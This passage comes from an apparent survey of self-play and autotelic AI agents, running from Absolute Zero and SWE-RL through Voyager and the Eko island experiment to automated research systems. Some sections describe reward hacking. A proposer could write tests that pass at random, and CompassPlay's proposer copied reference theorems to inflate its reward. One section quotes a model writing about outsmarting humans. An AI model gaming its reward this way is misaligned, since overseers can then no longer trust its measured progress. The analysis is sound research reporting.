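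The solver's true learning progress would be zero, as with guessing coin tosses, yet the proposer could keep receiving this reward. A task on which the solver's success rate had just risen from 0.20 to 0.50 would earn the proposer only 0.50.

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that a sufficiently capable proposer could deliberately exploit this kind of reward. If it controlled the tests, it could write one that passes at random. If the tests had to be deterministic, it could make the result depend on the exact text of the solver's code, making it just as unpredictable for the solver. A less powerful proposer could stick to one narrow skill, such as multiplication, and use longer numbers whenever the solver improved. These arguments are theoretical, and the researchers doubt that a model unaware of its training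 setup would find the cleverest strategies.

A more direct approach is to reward proposers for tasks that help. As *CompassPlay* (2026) explains, a method called SOAR trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed tasks and measures how much the copy improves on a set of reference problems. This is expensive, so CompassPlay estimates the benefit instead. It calculates the gradient $g$ for each task, which describes how training on that task would change the solver's weights, and compares it with the gradient for the reference problems:

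$$r = \cos(g_{\text{task}},\, g_{\text{ref}})$$

The reward is high if the two would push the weights in similar directions. In the paper's comparison, 200 steps of CompassPlay took 95 GPU-hours on average, while 20 steps of SOAR took 109.

CompassPlay also averaged higher scores than Absolute Zero's reward, with 58.4% against 56.9% on coding and 50.4% against 47.7% on mathematics. However, the reference set was 32 mathematics problems with solutions, so CompassPlay rewards progress towards a target that people chose, whereas CURIOUS and MAGELLAN measure progress on the goals the agent is practising.

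### What Absolute Zero achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on standard coding and mathematics problems, which were not part of the self-play training. Each score below is the average of a model's coding and mathematics scores.

| Starting model | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
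| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems by 1.8 points. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though self-play trained it only on code. But several models trained on mathematics problems still did better at mathematics, and Llama improved more with human-selected problems than with its own. All these models, which are small by current standards, had learned from large amounts of human text before self-play began, so "zero data" describes only the last stage of their training.

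The researchers then tested the system with parts removed, using a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model. The full method scored 46.8. The score fell to 43.3 with only deduction tasks and to 43.8 without earlier tasks in the prompt. It fell only to 45.4 when they rewarded just the solver, though the proposer still changed because the two shared weights. Variety in the tasks seems to have mattered more than learning which tasks to propose.

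The trained Llama model also produced some worrying text while proposing a task. It wrote that it should design a "ludicrous and convoluted" function, and that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and say that such systems still need oversight. The context partly explains the text, because the human-written prompt asked for a difficult puzzle to use as an IQ test, and the reward favoured puzzles that the solver usually failed. Both encouraged the model to write about outsmarting a solver, though nobody had asked it to outsmart people in general. The passage is not evidence that the model had a lasting goal of outsmarting people.

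### Software, theorems and games

Wei and colleagues applied self-play to real software. Their model explores a codebase, works out how to run its tests, and creates a bug by removing code or undoing past changes. It then deletes or weakens some of the tests to hide the bug. In its other role, the same model is given the original tests and must repair the code so that they pass. Failed repairs become new bugs to fix.

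Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the self-play model also outperformed a version trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty had almost the same effect as rewarding it only for valid bugs, but training only on bugs saved from earlier self-play worked less well. As in Absolute Zero, a fresh supply of tasks from the changing model seems to matter more than adjusting the proposer's reward. *SWE-growth* (2026) adds a frozen teacher model that attempts the same repairs as the student, which could help show whether a bug is unsolvable or just too hard for the student.

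Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, used self-play to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They started with 3,323 problems. For each one that the solver hadn't yet proved, a proposer wrote a related but easier problem. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters had solved more of the original problems than a related model with 671 billion. The comparison favours the small model because it had generated 6.3 million answers, while the large one had only four attempts per problem.

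*SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that plays three-dimensional video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The agent is a version of Google's Gemini model trained on gameplay. To help the agent improve itself, another Gemini model suggests tasks that seem achievable in the current situation. A third watches a video of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on the scored attempts.

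The researchers tried this in ASKA, a survival game that the agent had not trained on. They first used a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. The agent initially succeeded at less than a quarter of the tasks, but after several rounds of training it succeeded at all of them. Its average score also exceeded that of experienced human players. But the same kind of Gemini judge provided both the training reward and these scores, so the agent may partly have learned what earns high scores from the judge.

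A second experiment, in which Gemini also set the tasks, provides better evidence. When people instructed the trained agent to progress through the game, it got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour. In a third experiment, the agent practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that creates interactive worlds, and improved on most test tasks in natural landscapes.

Other researchers have trained agents to use computers. In *Search Self-play* (2025), one model writes questions with known answers and then searches for those answers. *SEAgent* (2025) has a separate model write increasingly difficult tasks for desktop software, and *EE-MCP* (2026) generates practice environments as well as tasks aimed at an agent's weaknesses.

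| System | Source of the tasks | Source of the solver's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The model itself | Python |
| Self-play SWE-RL | The model itself, using real codebases | Software tests selected by the model |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | A second copy of the starting model, using theorems people supplied | Lean |
| Search Self-play | The model itself, using a supplied list of answers | A language model that compares answers |
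| SEAgent | A separate task generator | A separate critic model |
| SIMA 2 | A separate Gemini model | Another Gemini model |

### When the tasks go bad

Long training runs often make the proposer worse. Bailey and colleagues found that their proposer drifted towards convoluted theorems when its reward depended only on difficulty. Over 80% of its theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with less than 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove many of these theorems, but proving them did little to help it solve the original problems.

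Their remedy was a "guide", a frozen copy of the starting model that scores each new problem for clarity and relevance. The proposer's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by this score. With the guide, the proportion of problems that the solver would eventually prove rose from an estimated 65.5% to 67.1%. The gain was small, although the problems visibly improved. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) addresses the same drift by having the proposer favour a more diverse set of theorems.

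Proposers can also settle on a few types of question. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that this happens early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving. *R-Diverse* (2026) keeps a memory of earlier questions and penalizes repetition. Another option is to stop training the proposer, which kept the model's outputs more varied in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025). However, Bailey and colleagues found that the solver soon mastered everything a frozen proposer could offer.

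A third problem is that a task may seem difficult only because it is flawed. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) reports that proposers often write faulty or unsolvable tasks when their reward depends on the solver's success rate. It rewards the proposer only for tasks that pass a quality check. *Search Self-play* keeps a question only if the model can answer it when given relevant documents.

More sophisticated rewards create new loopholes. When CompassPlay's proposer could see the theorem it was supposed to help with, it learned to copy that theorem, because a copy produces almost the same gradient as the original. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

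Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that filtering tasks matters more than designing the reward. They trained models to predict the output of Python programs, with and without a filter to remove programs that failed or gave inconsistent outputs. The starting model was right 14% of the time. With the filter, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71%, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with its own other answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried.

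The reward still matters even when the tasks are sound. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which every program has one definite output. Without the filter, models rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% or 18%. Problems could also start before they showed in test results. In the Python experiment, letting through 5% of the faulty programs opened a large gap between how often the solver agreed with itself and how often it was right, while its test accuracy held up.

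### How much the model chooses

Absolute Zero is autotelic by the looser standard most researchers use. Its model generates goals, Python tests them, and the results change both what the model can do and what it proposes next. CURIOUS could only fill in coordinates for four kinds of goal, whereas this model can write entire programs.

But people chose the three kinds of puzzle, the programming language, the reward and the instruction to make the puzzles hard. The model can't choose to practise anything else. It also keeps no record of how well it has done on each kind of task, so it can't tell whether it is improving at one and stuck on another. SIMA 2 has a wider range of goals, but a separate model sets them for the model that acts, so, as with ELLM, only the whole system could count as autotelic. People also told the task-setting model to focus on skills that help with progress in the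 game.

Giving a model more freedom to choose its goals usually makes success harder to check. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) requires a mathematical proof that each program meets its specification. A solver can't fake such a proof, but the method only works for tasks that people or models can specify formally. In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) let a model write open-ended questions about documents, and a frozen copy of the starting model writes a marking guide for each question and grades the answers. Scores on open-ended tests rose by up to 10.4 points, and the quality of the marking guides was the main limit on further improvement.

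Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, train the judge as well. The judge learns from pairs of answers in which one is expected to be better because of how a model produced it. For example, the method assumes that the solver's answer is better than the proposer's. The judge can therefore improve alongside the solver without human ratings, but when the assumption is wrong, it learns to prefer the worse answer.

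## Agents that set goals while their weights stay fixed

Self-play changes a model's weights, but most language-model agents run on fixed weights. In the classical design, an agent sets goals in order to learn. CURIOUS, for example, pushes cubes so that its network gets better at it. If the network can't improve, it is less clear what an agent gains by practising.

### Where learning could happen

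One view is that an agent with frozen weights can't be autotelic because it doesn't learn. The definition in the survey by Colas and colleagues supports this, since it requires an agent to *learn* to set and solve its own problems. A frozen model that invents a project uses abilities it already had, and the model is unchanged when the session ends.

The other answer is that the agent can learn outside its weights. Its policy can be written as

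$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s, g, m),$$

the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ with goal $g$, where $\theta$ are the weights and $m$ is any other text or code that the scaffold supplies. Training changes $\theta$. An agent with frozen weights can only change $m$, for example by writing down a technique that worked. If the new $m$ makes the agent more likely to reach $g$, its competence at $g$ has risen, and a rise in competence is what researchers measure in agents that do train.

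The first answer also fits poorly with how researchers have used the word. LMA3 stored what it learned in a dictionary, not in weights, yet its designers called it autotelic. It seems more useful to ask whether what an agent stores makes it better at anything, and whether it affects what the agent tries next. Researchers can test the first by deleting the stored material and checking whether the ability disappears.

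### Voyager's library of programs

Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is an early system of this kind. It plays Minecraft using the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. GPT-4 receives a text description of the game rather than seeing the screen, and writes programs that control the player.

In each round, GPT-4 proposes the next task, a step called the automatic curriculum. Its prompt lists the player's possessions, surroundings and health, along with the tasks the player has completed or failed. The researchers set the overall direction by including in the prompt an ultimate goal, to discover as many diverse things as possible, and an instruction that the next task should not be too hard.

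GPT-4 then writes a program for the task. The software runs it and returns any error messages and feedback from the game, for instance that the player needs two more planks to make sticks. GPT-4, prompted separately, judges whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to change. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

When the verifier accepts a program, the system saves it in a skill library under a description of what it does. For later tasks, the system retrieves the five saved programs whose descriptions seem most relevant, and GPT-4 can build new programs from them.

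Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as earlier language-model agents that the researchers adapted to the game. Using a random curriculum reduced the number of items by 93%, because some tasks are too hard if attempted out of order. Removing the verifier reduced it by 73%. Without the library, the agent did well at first but later made little progress.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the library was useful elsewhere by putting the agent in a new world, without any possessions, and giving it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. The table combines three attempts at each task.

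| Agent in the new world | Successful attempts | Average rounds needed, by task |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager with its library | 12 of 12 | 18 to 21 |
| Voyager without its library | 11 of 12 | 26 to 36 |
| AutoGPT, an earlier agent | 0 of 12 | – |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 4 of 12 | 30 to 39 |

The library made Voyager faster, but GPT-4 could do nearly all of the tasks without it, presumably because it already knew a lot about Minecraft. The AutoGPT result is more striking because AutoGPT had never practised these skills, yet it got better at the game when the researchers gave it Voyager's files. This kind of transfer would be difficult with skills stored in a network's weights.

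Voyager has most of the autotelic loop, but it estimates its competence only crudely, by keeping lists of successes and failures for GPT-4 to interpret. Its curriculum also sometimes set a copper sword as a goal, although the game didn't have one, and its verifier once failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the player had killed a spider.

### An agent that kept checking for prime numbers

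*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* describes an agent with less direction from its prompts than Voyager had, and less to do in its environment. It runs on Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, and works in a folder that includes its own source code. Before acting, it has to write down a task. If a user has supplied one, the agent may refine or replace it. The conversation is lost at the end of each run, so the agent can carry over only what it has saved in a file.

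The agent carried out detailed instructions well. It could find a task in one file, solve it and write the answer in another. When a user asked what the next query would be, it found the program that stored the queries and read the answer there. But it often gave up on vague requests, and it did not seem to recognise the source code in its folder as its own.

The agent also solved its own tasks very well, but it chose them badly. Left to itself, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs to test for perfect and square numbers. These are common exercises in such models' training text. The agent explored its folder only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files.

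Some of the repetition came from poor notes. If the agent didn't record a task, or recorded the result without the task, it was likely to set itself the same task in the next run. It chose the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent complied in the next run, but it didn't save the advice and soon lost it.

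The researchers conclude that language models are trained to solve one problem at a time, and that to become strong open-ended agents they would need training in managing memory, exploring and choosing tasks. This conclusion is close to the view that an agent with frozen weights can't be autotelic, although the paper doesn't go that far. Its observations are qualitative, and a larger model might keep better notes. The file seems to have helped the agent mainly as a record of what it had already done, since having written a leap-year checker doesn't make an agent much better at writing a palindrome checker.

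An agent can also choose its own activities without aiming to improve. *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes D2A, a simulated person with eleven desires, including food, company and cleanliness. Each desire has a current level and a target level, and the current levels drop at random over time. At each step, a language model proposes three activities, predicts how each would affect the desires and picks the best. The designers chose the desires. They tested how human the agent's day looked and how well it met its targets, but not whether it learned anything.

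### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos and colleagues used a much stronger model and directly tested how useful its notes were. Their agent, Eko, is a coding assistant with a simulated body, a folder of files for memory and a program that keeps it running. In the main experiment, 13 Eko agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent thirty hours alone on a separate copy of the same island.

The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and several raised platforms, the highest of which is called the Spire. The agent receives the position and shape of every object as text, and can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw objects. There is no score. The island has a hidden feature that produces new cubes when the agent throws the rock hard enough.

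Every hour, the software clears the conversation and resets the island, leaving only the agent's folder unchanged. The folder contains two memory files. One is a log of events, which the agent can add to but not rewrite. The other holds knowledge and techniques, which the agent can revise. At the start of each hour, the model receives the whole knowledge file and a one-line summary of each event in the log.

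Another file describes Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring and learning. Eko can't end the run early, because whenever it stops, an automatic message prompts it to continue doing whatever it wants.

The agents spent their time differently. Eight reached the top of the Spire, one in the second hour and another only in the thirtieth. Four built towers at least ten blocks high. Agent 12 arranged the cubes into a picture in each of 25 consecutive sessions. It read the list of pictures it had already made and chose a subject that wasn't on it, such as a sailboat to go with an earlier anchor. Its notes clearly influenced its goals, but it was choosing for novelty, and nothing suggests that it was tracking where it was improving. Some agents also rested, answering each request to continue with a single full stop.

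### Is it play?

Cloos and colleagues looked for four features that scholars of play have described in people and animals.

- **Self-made rules.** Agent 1 placed eight cubes around a structure and tried to circle it by hopping from cube to cube without touching the ground.
- **Repetition with variation.** The same agent began by throwing and catching a block, and over many hours worked up to juggling several objects.
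- **Make-believe.** Agent 10 laid out twelve blocks as a clock face and, when the real time was 16:00, stood where the hour hand should be.
- **Goals held lightly.** Agents pursued goals that served no further purpose, and changed or dropped them along the way.

The last feature is that the agents are autotelic in the older, psychological sense. The researchers' main example is a juggling record. Agent 10 believed it had juggled two blocks for ten cycles, and built a monument to celebrate. It then tried for fifty cycles and apparently managed them in 2.4 seconds. But a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, and the agent noticed that its record was impossible. Its program had been grabbing each block again just after letting go. The agent cancelled the record, corrected its notes and added a pause to the program. It then completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

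This is good evidence that the agent could check its own test of success and make it stricter. It is less clear whether the agent juggled for the sake of juggling, since an agent trying to set an accurate record for its memory file might have done the same.

A language model, Claude Opus 5, also did the scoring. It read transcripts from three Claude models, without being told which was which, and rated episodes on each feature. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. The judge could count an episode only if the agent did something observable on the island, so talking about play wasn't enough. But it still relied on the agent's words to interpret those actions, since twelve blocks in a circle are a clock only if the agent treats them as one. The scores are also totals across episodes, so an agent that did more could score higher even if its episodes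 were no more playful.

### Did the agents learn anything?

To find out, the researchers compared the 13 agents with 13 new ones that had the same model and software but empty memory files. Each agent had one hour on a fresh island to pursue each of four goals.

| Goal | After thirty hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 62% built more than two; the most was 16 | 15% built more than two; the most was 6 |
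| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

The island starts with enough cubes for only two five-block towers, so an agent that built more must have learned to make cubes with the rock. Nearly all experienced agents had written down how to do this. New agents could discover it within the hour, and one did after declaring the task finished, but most did not. Experience did not help with the tallest tower, perhaps because an agent can learn to stack blocks well enough during the test.

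The weights were identical in both groups, so the difference must come from the files, which is hard to reconcile with the view that frozen weights rule out learning. But the experiment doesn't show that the agents learned more because they chose their own goals. Comparing them with agents that had spent thirty hours on assigned tasks, or had explored at random and taken notes, would help test this, much as earlier researchers compared learning progress with random choice.

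### Deleting a skill

Cloos and colleagues then edited the memories of three agents. For each agent, they removed every mention of one piece of knowledge from both files and ran the edited and original versions five times on each goal.

The researchers deleted Agent 2's notes on making cubes with the rock. The number of five-block towers it built fell from six to two, the most the original cubes allow. The skill was stored in the notes, so the researchers could remove it with little effect on the agent's other scores.

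Agent 7 had wrongly written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted this advice, the agent built significantly taller towers. Similar mistakes may explain why two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, shorter than any of the new agents' towers.

The third edit removed Agent 1's note that a block goes higher if the agent throws it while jumping. The agent then took 19 minutes to throw a block onto the Spire, compared with one minute before the edit. But it did better at putting as many objects as possible on the Spire, probably because it went back to carrying them up, which was slower but more reliable. A true belief can also make an agent worse at a task if it leads the agent to use the wrong method.

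The edits are the most convincing part of the study because they link particular sentences to particular abilities. But they cover only three agents, and the researchers chose which ones to edit. Running the same edited memory five times shows that the effect is repeatable for that agent, but not how often it would occur in other agents.

### A throw the designers didn't know about

The researchers had built the cube-making rock into the island to see whether agents would find it. They did not know about the jumping throw, which six of the 13 agents discovered.

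According to its records, Agent 1 could throw a block straight up to a height of 19.55 while standing still, just below the top of the Spire at 20. It expected a throw during a jump to reach about 26, but the block reached 32.24. Agent 1 suggested that some of its own upward speed was passing to the block. If so, a throw made while falling should not go as high as one made from the ground, even though the agent would release the block from higher up. The agent tried this, and the block reached only 16.27.

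The explanation was right. In the island's code, the velocity of a thrown object is

$$\vec v_{\text{object}} = s\,\hat d + 6\,\hat y + 0.35\,\vec v_{\text{body}},$$

where $s$ is the speed of the throw (at most 10), $\hat d$ its direction, $\hat y$ the upward direction and $\vec v_{\text{body}}$ the agent's own velocity. A rising agent adds to the throw and a falling one takes away from it. The last term was in the code because GPT-5.5, which wrote the program for the island, had included it without being asked.

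Real objects keep the velocity of whoever throws them. Claude would have met this basic physics many times in training, but the agent discovered that it also holds on this island. It then used the finding to set itself new goals. In the next session, it tested the best moment to let go during a jump, and later it built a platform to see how much height that would add. The notes partly filled the role of a competence estimate in the classical loop, because what the agent had learned affected what it tried next.

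### When a note stops an agent from trying

Agent 12, which made all the pictures, never got onto a raised platform. Early on, it measured a jump and concluded that jumping raised its body by only about two centimetres. It labelled this "verified" and added advice not to waste time trying to climb. All the other agents recorded how to reach higher platforms by combining a jump with a move. Agent 12 followed its own advice for thirty hours, and again in the tests.

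The random choices built into CURIOUS partly protect it from this, because it would eventually have tried jumping again. Eko has no such rule. If its notes list something as impossible, the agent may never collect the evidence that would correct them.

Agents sometimes corrected themselves. Agent 9 had recorded as fact that it couldn't place the rock, but it tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock as a step to reach the Spire. These corrections depended on the agent happening to doubt its notes. The files grew steadily throughout the runs, and agents rarely deleted anything. Cloos and colleagues suggest letting several agents compare notes, since different agents tended to hold different false beliefs.

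### How much came from the instructions?

In *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026), Cloos says the team wanted as few constraints as possible, but the agents still received a good deal of encouragement. Their personality file included an instruction to be curious, and automatic messages kept them going. The hourly resets also helped, because agents that ran for several hours without one became less active and often fell into idle loops.

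The researchers tested part of this by running five more Claude agents without the personality file and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so the agents were probably not just acting out a description of a curious character, although five runs could miss a moderate effect.

However, these agents still had the two memory files, which contained instructions. The knowledge file was for recording what the agent "can do", and its instructions suggested marking some entries as hypotheses and noting what would confirm or refute them. An empty file for techniques gives an agent a reason to look for some. The instructions may also have encouraged the experiments that Cloos and colleagues compare to a scientist's. Running agents with memory files without instructions, or with no memory files, would show how much the instructions and files affected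 their behavior.

The choice of model seems to matter more than the personality. The researchers gave five agents based on GPT-5.5 and five based on Kimi K2.6 the full set of instructions, and both groups did a much narrower range of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, none of the Kimi agents reported making patterns on the ground, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or organising their files. In a separate count, a language-model judge found about 38 playful episodes per run for Opus 4.7, 22 for Kimi K2.6 and 15 for GPT-5.5.

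Each model ran in its own company's coding software, which may explain some of the difference. But if most of it comes from the models, then much of an agent's tendency to invent activities was already in its weights, from training, when it arrived on the island. The agent could learn from its notes to throw higher or decide never to climb, but the notes built on that existing tendency.

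## Systems that generate research questions and capability tests

One of the agents on Cloos and colleagues' island threw a block while falling, to test its explanation of why jumping throws went higher. Its goal was briefly to answer a question, and several other systems set themselves almost only goals of this kind. They try to find out, for example, whether a model can solve a certain kind of puzzle or whether two columns of a dataset are related.

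Research questions do not fit the usual definition of a goal well. A robot arm fails if it leaves a cube in the wrong spot, but an experiment that refutes its hypothesis succeeds if the result is sound. Success therefore has to depend on the quality of the experiment, not its outcome. Even a sound experiment can answer a question that was not worth asking, and that is much harder to test for.

### One model writes tests for another

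*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) introduces ACD, a system that automates the informal testing people often do to get to know a new language model. A "scientist" model invents tests and a "subject" model takes them. The same model can play both roles.

ACD keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with a few trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist receives a random sample from the archive and writes a new family of tasks in Python. The code contains several versions of the task, instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers. Some tasks have a single correct answer that the code can check, while GPT-4o judges the answers to others, such as creative writing. The scientist reviews its draft and adjusts the difficulty based on how easily the subject solves it.

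The program then finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist decides whether the new task is "interestingly new", an idea taken from OMNI. If it is, the subject attempts the task several times. The program archives the task as a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and as a failure mode if it consistently fails. Later rounds can use the archived task as an example.

GPT-4o, now an old model, both proposed and attempted the tasks. Over 5,000 rounds, it generated 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, at about ten cents per task. It solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed some very easy tasks. In one, it had to reverse the order of the words in a sentence, capitalize each word and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two but didn't replace "dog". About a fifth of its proposals still passed the novelty filter at the end of the run, so the list was far from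 complete.

The researchers also tried other pairs of models.

| Scientist | Subject | New tasks in 5,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 1,395 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 |

Changing the scientist, the model that writes the tests, altered the list of tasks far more than changing the subject did. As the scientist, Claude proposed more unusual tasks, such as designing a language for a species that uses echolocation. But the scientist also decides which of its own tasks are new, so Claude may have been more lenient in judging novelty as well as more inventive.

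To check the results, the researchers surveyed people about the tasks from the run with GPT-4o in both roles. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with the participants' judgments, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. The automatic judge was slightly too generous and agreed with people less on the tasks they rated very difficult.

A task can also look valid until someone works through it. In one of the successes the paper highlights, GPT-4o has to identify a solid object from three views. Read literally, the front view shows a square four units high with a triangle three units high on top, which makes seven, but the side view is five units high, so no object fits both.

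ACD generates goals and chooses among them by novelty, and its archive of earlier tasks shapes what it tries next. It doesn't select goals by learning progress, because the model it tests isn't learning. The archive does improve, and researchers can use it to test other models. Lu, Hu and Clune suggest that models could also train on the tasks, which would bring ACD closer to self-play.

### Research ideas that become papers

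*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that takes machine learning research from an idea to a finished paper. A person names a research area, and a language model builds up an archive of ideas within it. Each idea includes a title, an experimental plan and an explanation of why the question would be interesting. The system searches the scientific literature and drops ideas that are too similar to published work.

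The system then runs the experiments, takes notes on the results, writes the paper and reviews it. In one mode, people give it working code for a well-known algorithm to start from. In the other, it writes its own code, tries many variants and develops the best ones further.

The researchers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organizers' permission. They gave the system the workshop's theme, the limitations of deep learning, and chose the most promising results at each stage, but did not edit the papers. One paper reported a negative result, which suited the workshop's focus on ideas that hadn't worked. It received an average score of 6.33, high enough that the organizers said they would probably have accepted it. The researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any accepted paper.

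This shows that the system can produce an acceptable workshop paper, but it is weaker evidence of how well the system chooses questions. People selected among its ideas, the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the other two papers fell short of acceptance. The researchers reviewed all three papers themselves and judged none good enough for the main conference. They list naive or underdeveloped ideas among the common failures, and say it is unclear whether AI systems can make great conceptual leaps.

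Using the system's reviewer to choose which ideas to pursue would also be risky. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected papers) was 66%. Human reviewers in an earlier study of a different conference also scored 66%, but they made the opposite kind of mistake.

| Reviewer | Good papers rejected | Weak papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
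| People | 52% | 17% |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | 17% | 52% |

"Good" and "weak" here refer only to the decisions of the conference or the other reviewers. Even so, a system that treated this reviewer's approval as success would count about half of its weak papers as successes. Lu and colleagues' finding that newer language models produce better papers also relies on this reviewer.

The AI Scientist does not yet build on its earlier discoveries. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune, who worked on both this system and ACD, imagines a next step in which communities of AI agents make discoveries that each build on previous ones. A classical autotelic agent already does something like this when it uses easy goals as stepping stones to harder ones.

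### Questions in the service of an objective

A scientist gives Kosmos an objective and a dataset. In each cycle, it runs up to ten data analyses and literature searches, adds summaries of the results to a shared record, and uses the record to propose the next tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours. When Kosmos judges that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports that link every statement to a publication or to the code behind it.

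In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe a run of the system on data from mouse brains. The objective was to find metabolic changes that might explain why cooling protects the brain from injury. Kosmos compared cooled and uncooled brains and found the biggest changes in nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The cooled brains seemed to be recycling old nucleotides, which saves energy. A human team had already reached the same conclusion but had not yet published it.

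Kosmos then asked whether the brains might be making new nucleotides instead. It found no strong correlation with the raw materials and ruled this out. The question was sensible, but the data couldn't answer it because they recorded how much of each substance was present at only one moment. Distinguishing recycling from new production would require measurements over time.

These questions are internal goals because Kosmos generates them without help, but they are not intrinsic goals because they only serve the scientist's objective. That objective almost entirely determines what Kosmos investigates, though the system has a lot of freedom in how it does so.

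Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that interpreted the two together. The system is therefore least accurate when it interprets its results, and it needs the same kind of interpretation to choose its next question.

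Researchers who worked with Kosmos estimated that one 20-cycle run was equivalent to about six months of their own work. The developers separately calculated 4.1 months. They assumed that a person would take two hours for each of the 166 data analyses in an average run and 15 minutes for each of the 1,500 papers, or about 707 hours in total. But this calculation also assumes that a person would have needed to do every analysis and read every paper, and an expert might have known which ones to skip.

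### Surprise as a goal signal

AutoDiscovery (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) receives a dataset but no research question. It chooses its own hypotheses by looking for results that change a language model's beliefs. It measures this change with Bayesian surprise, the distance between the model's beliefs before and after it receives the evidence.

For each hypothesis, the program asks the model $n$ times whether it is true. It then writes and runs code to test the hypothesis on the data, shows the model the results and asks $n$ times again. If the model says "true" $k$ times before the experiment and $k'$ times after it, the two beliefs are

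$$P_{\text{before}} = \text{Beta}(1 + k,\; 1 + n - k)$$

$$P_{\text{after}} = \text{Beta}(1 + k + k',\; 1 + (n - k) + (n - k'))$$

A Beta distribution is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, here showing how plausible each degree of support for the hypothesis is. The mean of $\text{Beta}(a, b)$ is $a/(a+b)$. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

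$$\text{BS} = D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{after}} \,\Vert\, P_{\text{before}})$$

The result counts as a surprise only if the mean also reaches or crosses 0.5, so that the model no longer leans the same way.

Suppose the hypothesis is that students give higher ratings to teachers of small classes, and $n = 10$. Before the experiment, the model outputs "true" 8 times out of 10, so the belief is $\text{Beta}(9, 3)$, with a mean of 0.75. The data show no such pattern, and the model now outputs "true" only once out of 10. The new belief is $\text{Beta}(10, 12)$, with a mean of 0.45. The mean has crossed 0.5, the divergence is about 2.4, and the program records a surprise.

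If the model had said "true" three times after the experiment, the new mean would have been $12/22$, or 0.55, and the result would not have counted, even though the model would have answered "false" most of the time. The formula adds the old answers to the new ones, so only very strong evidence can overturn a confident belief.

The program arranges its hypotheses in a tree, in which each new hypothesis builds on the experiments in the branch above it. To decide which branch to extend, it gives each one the score

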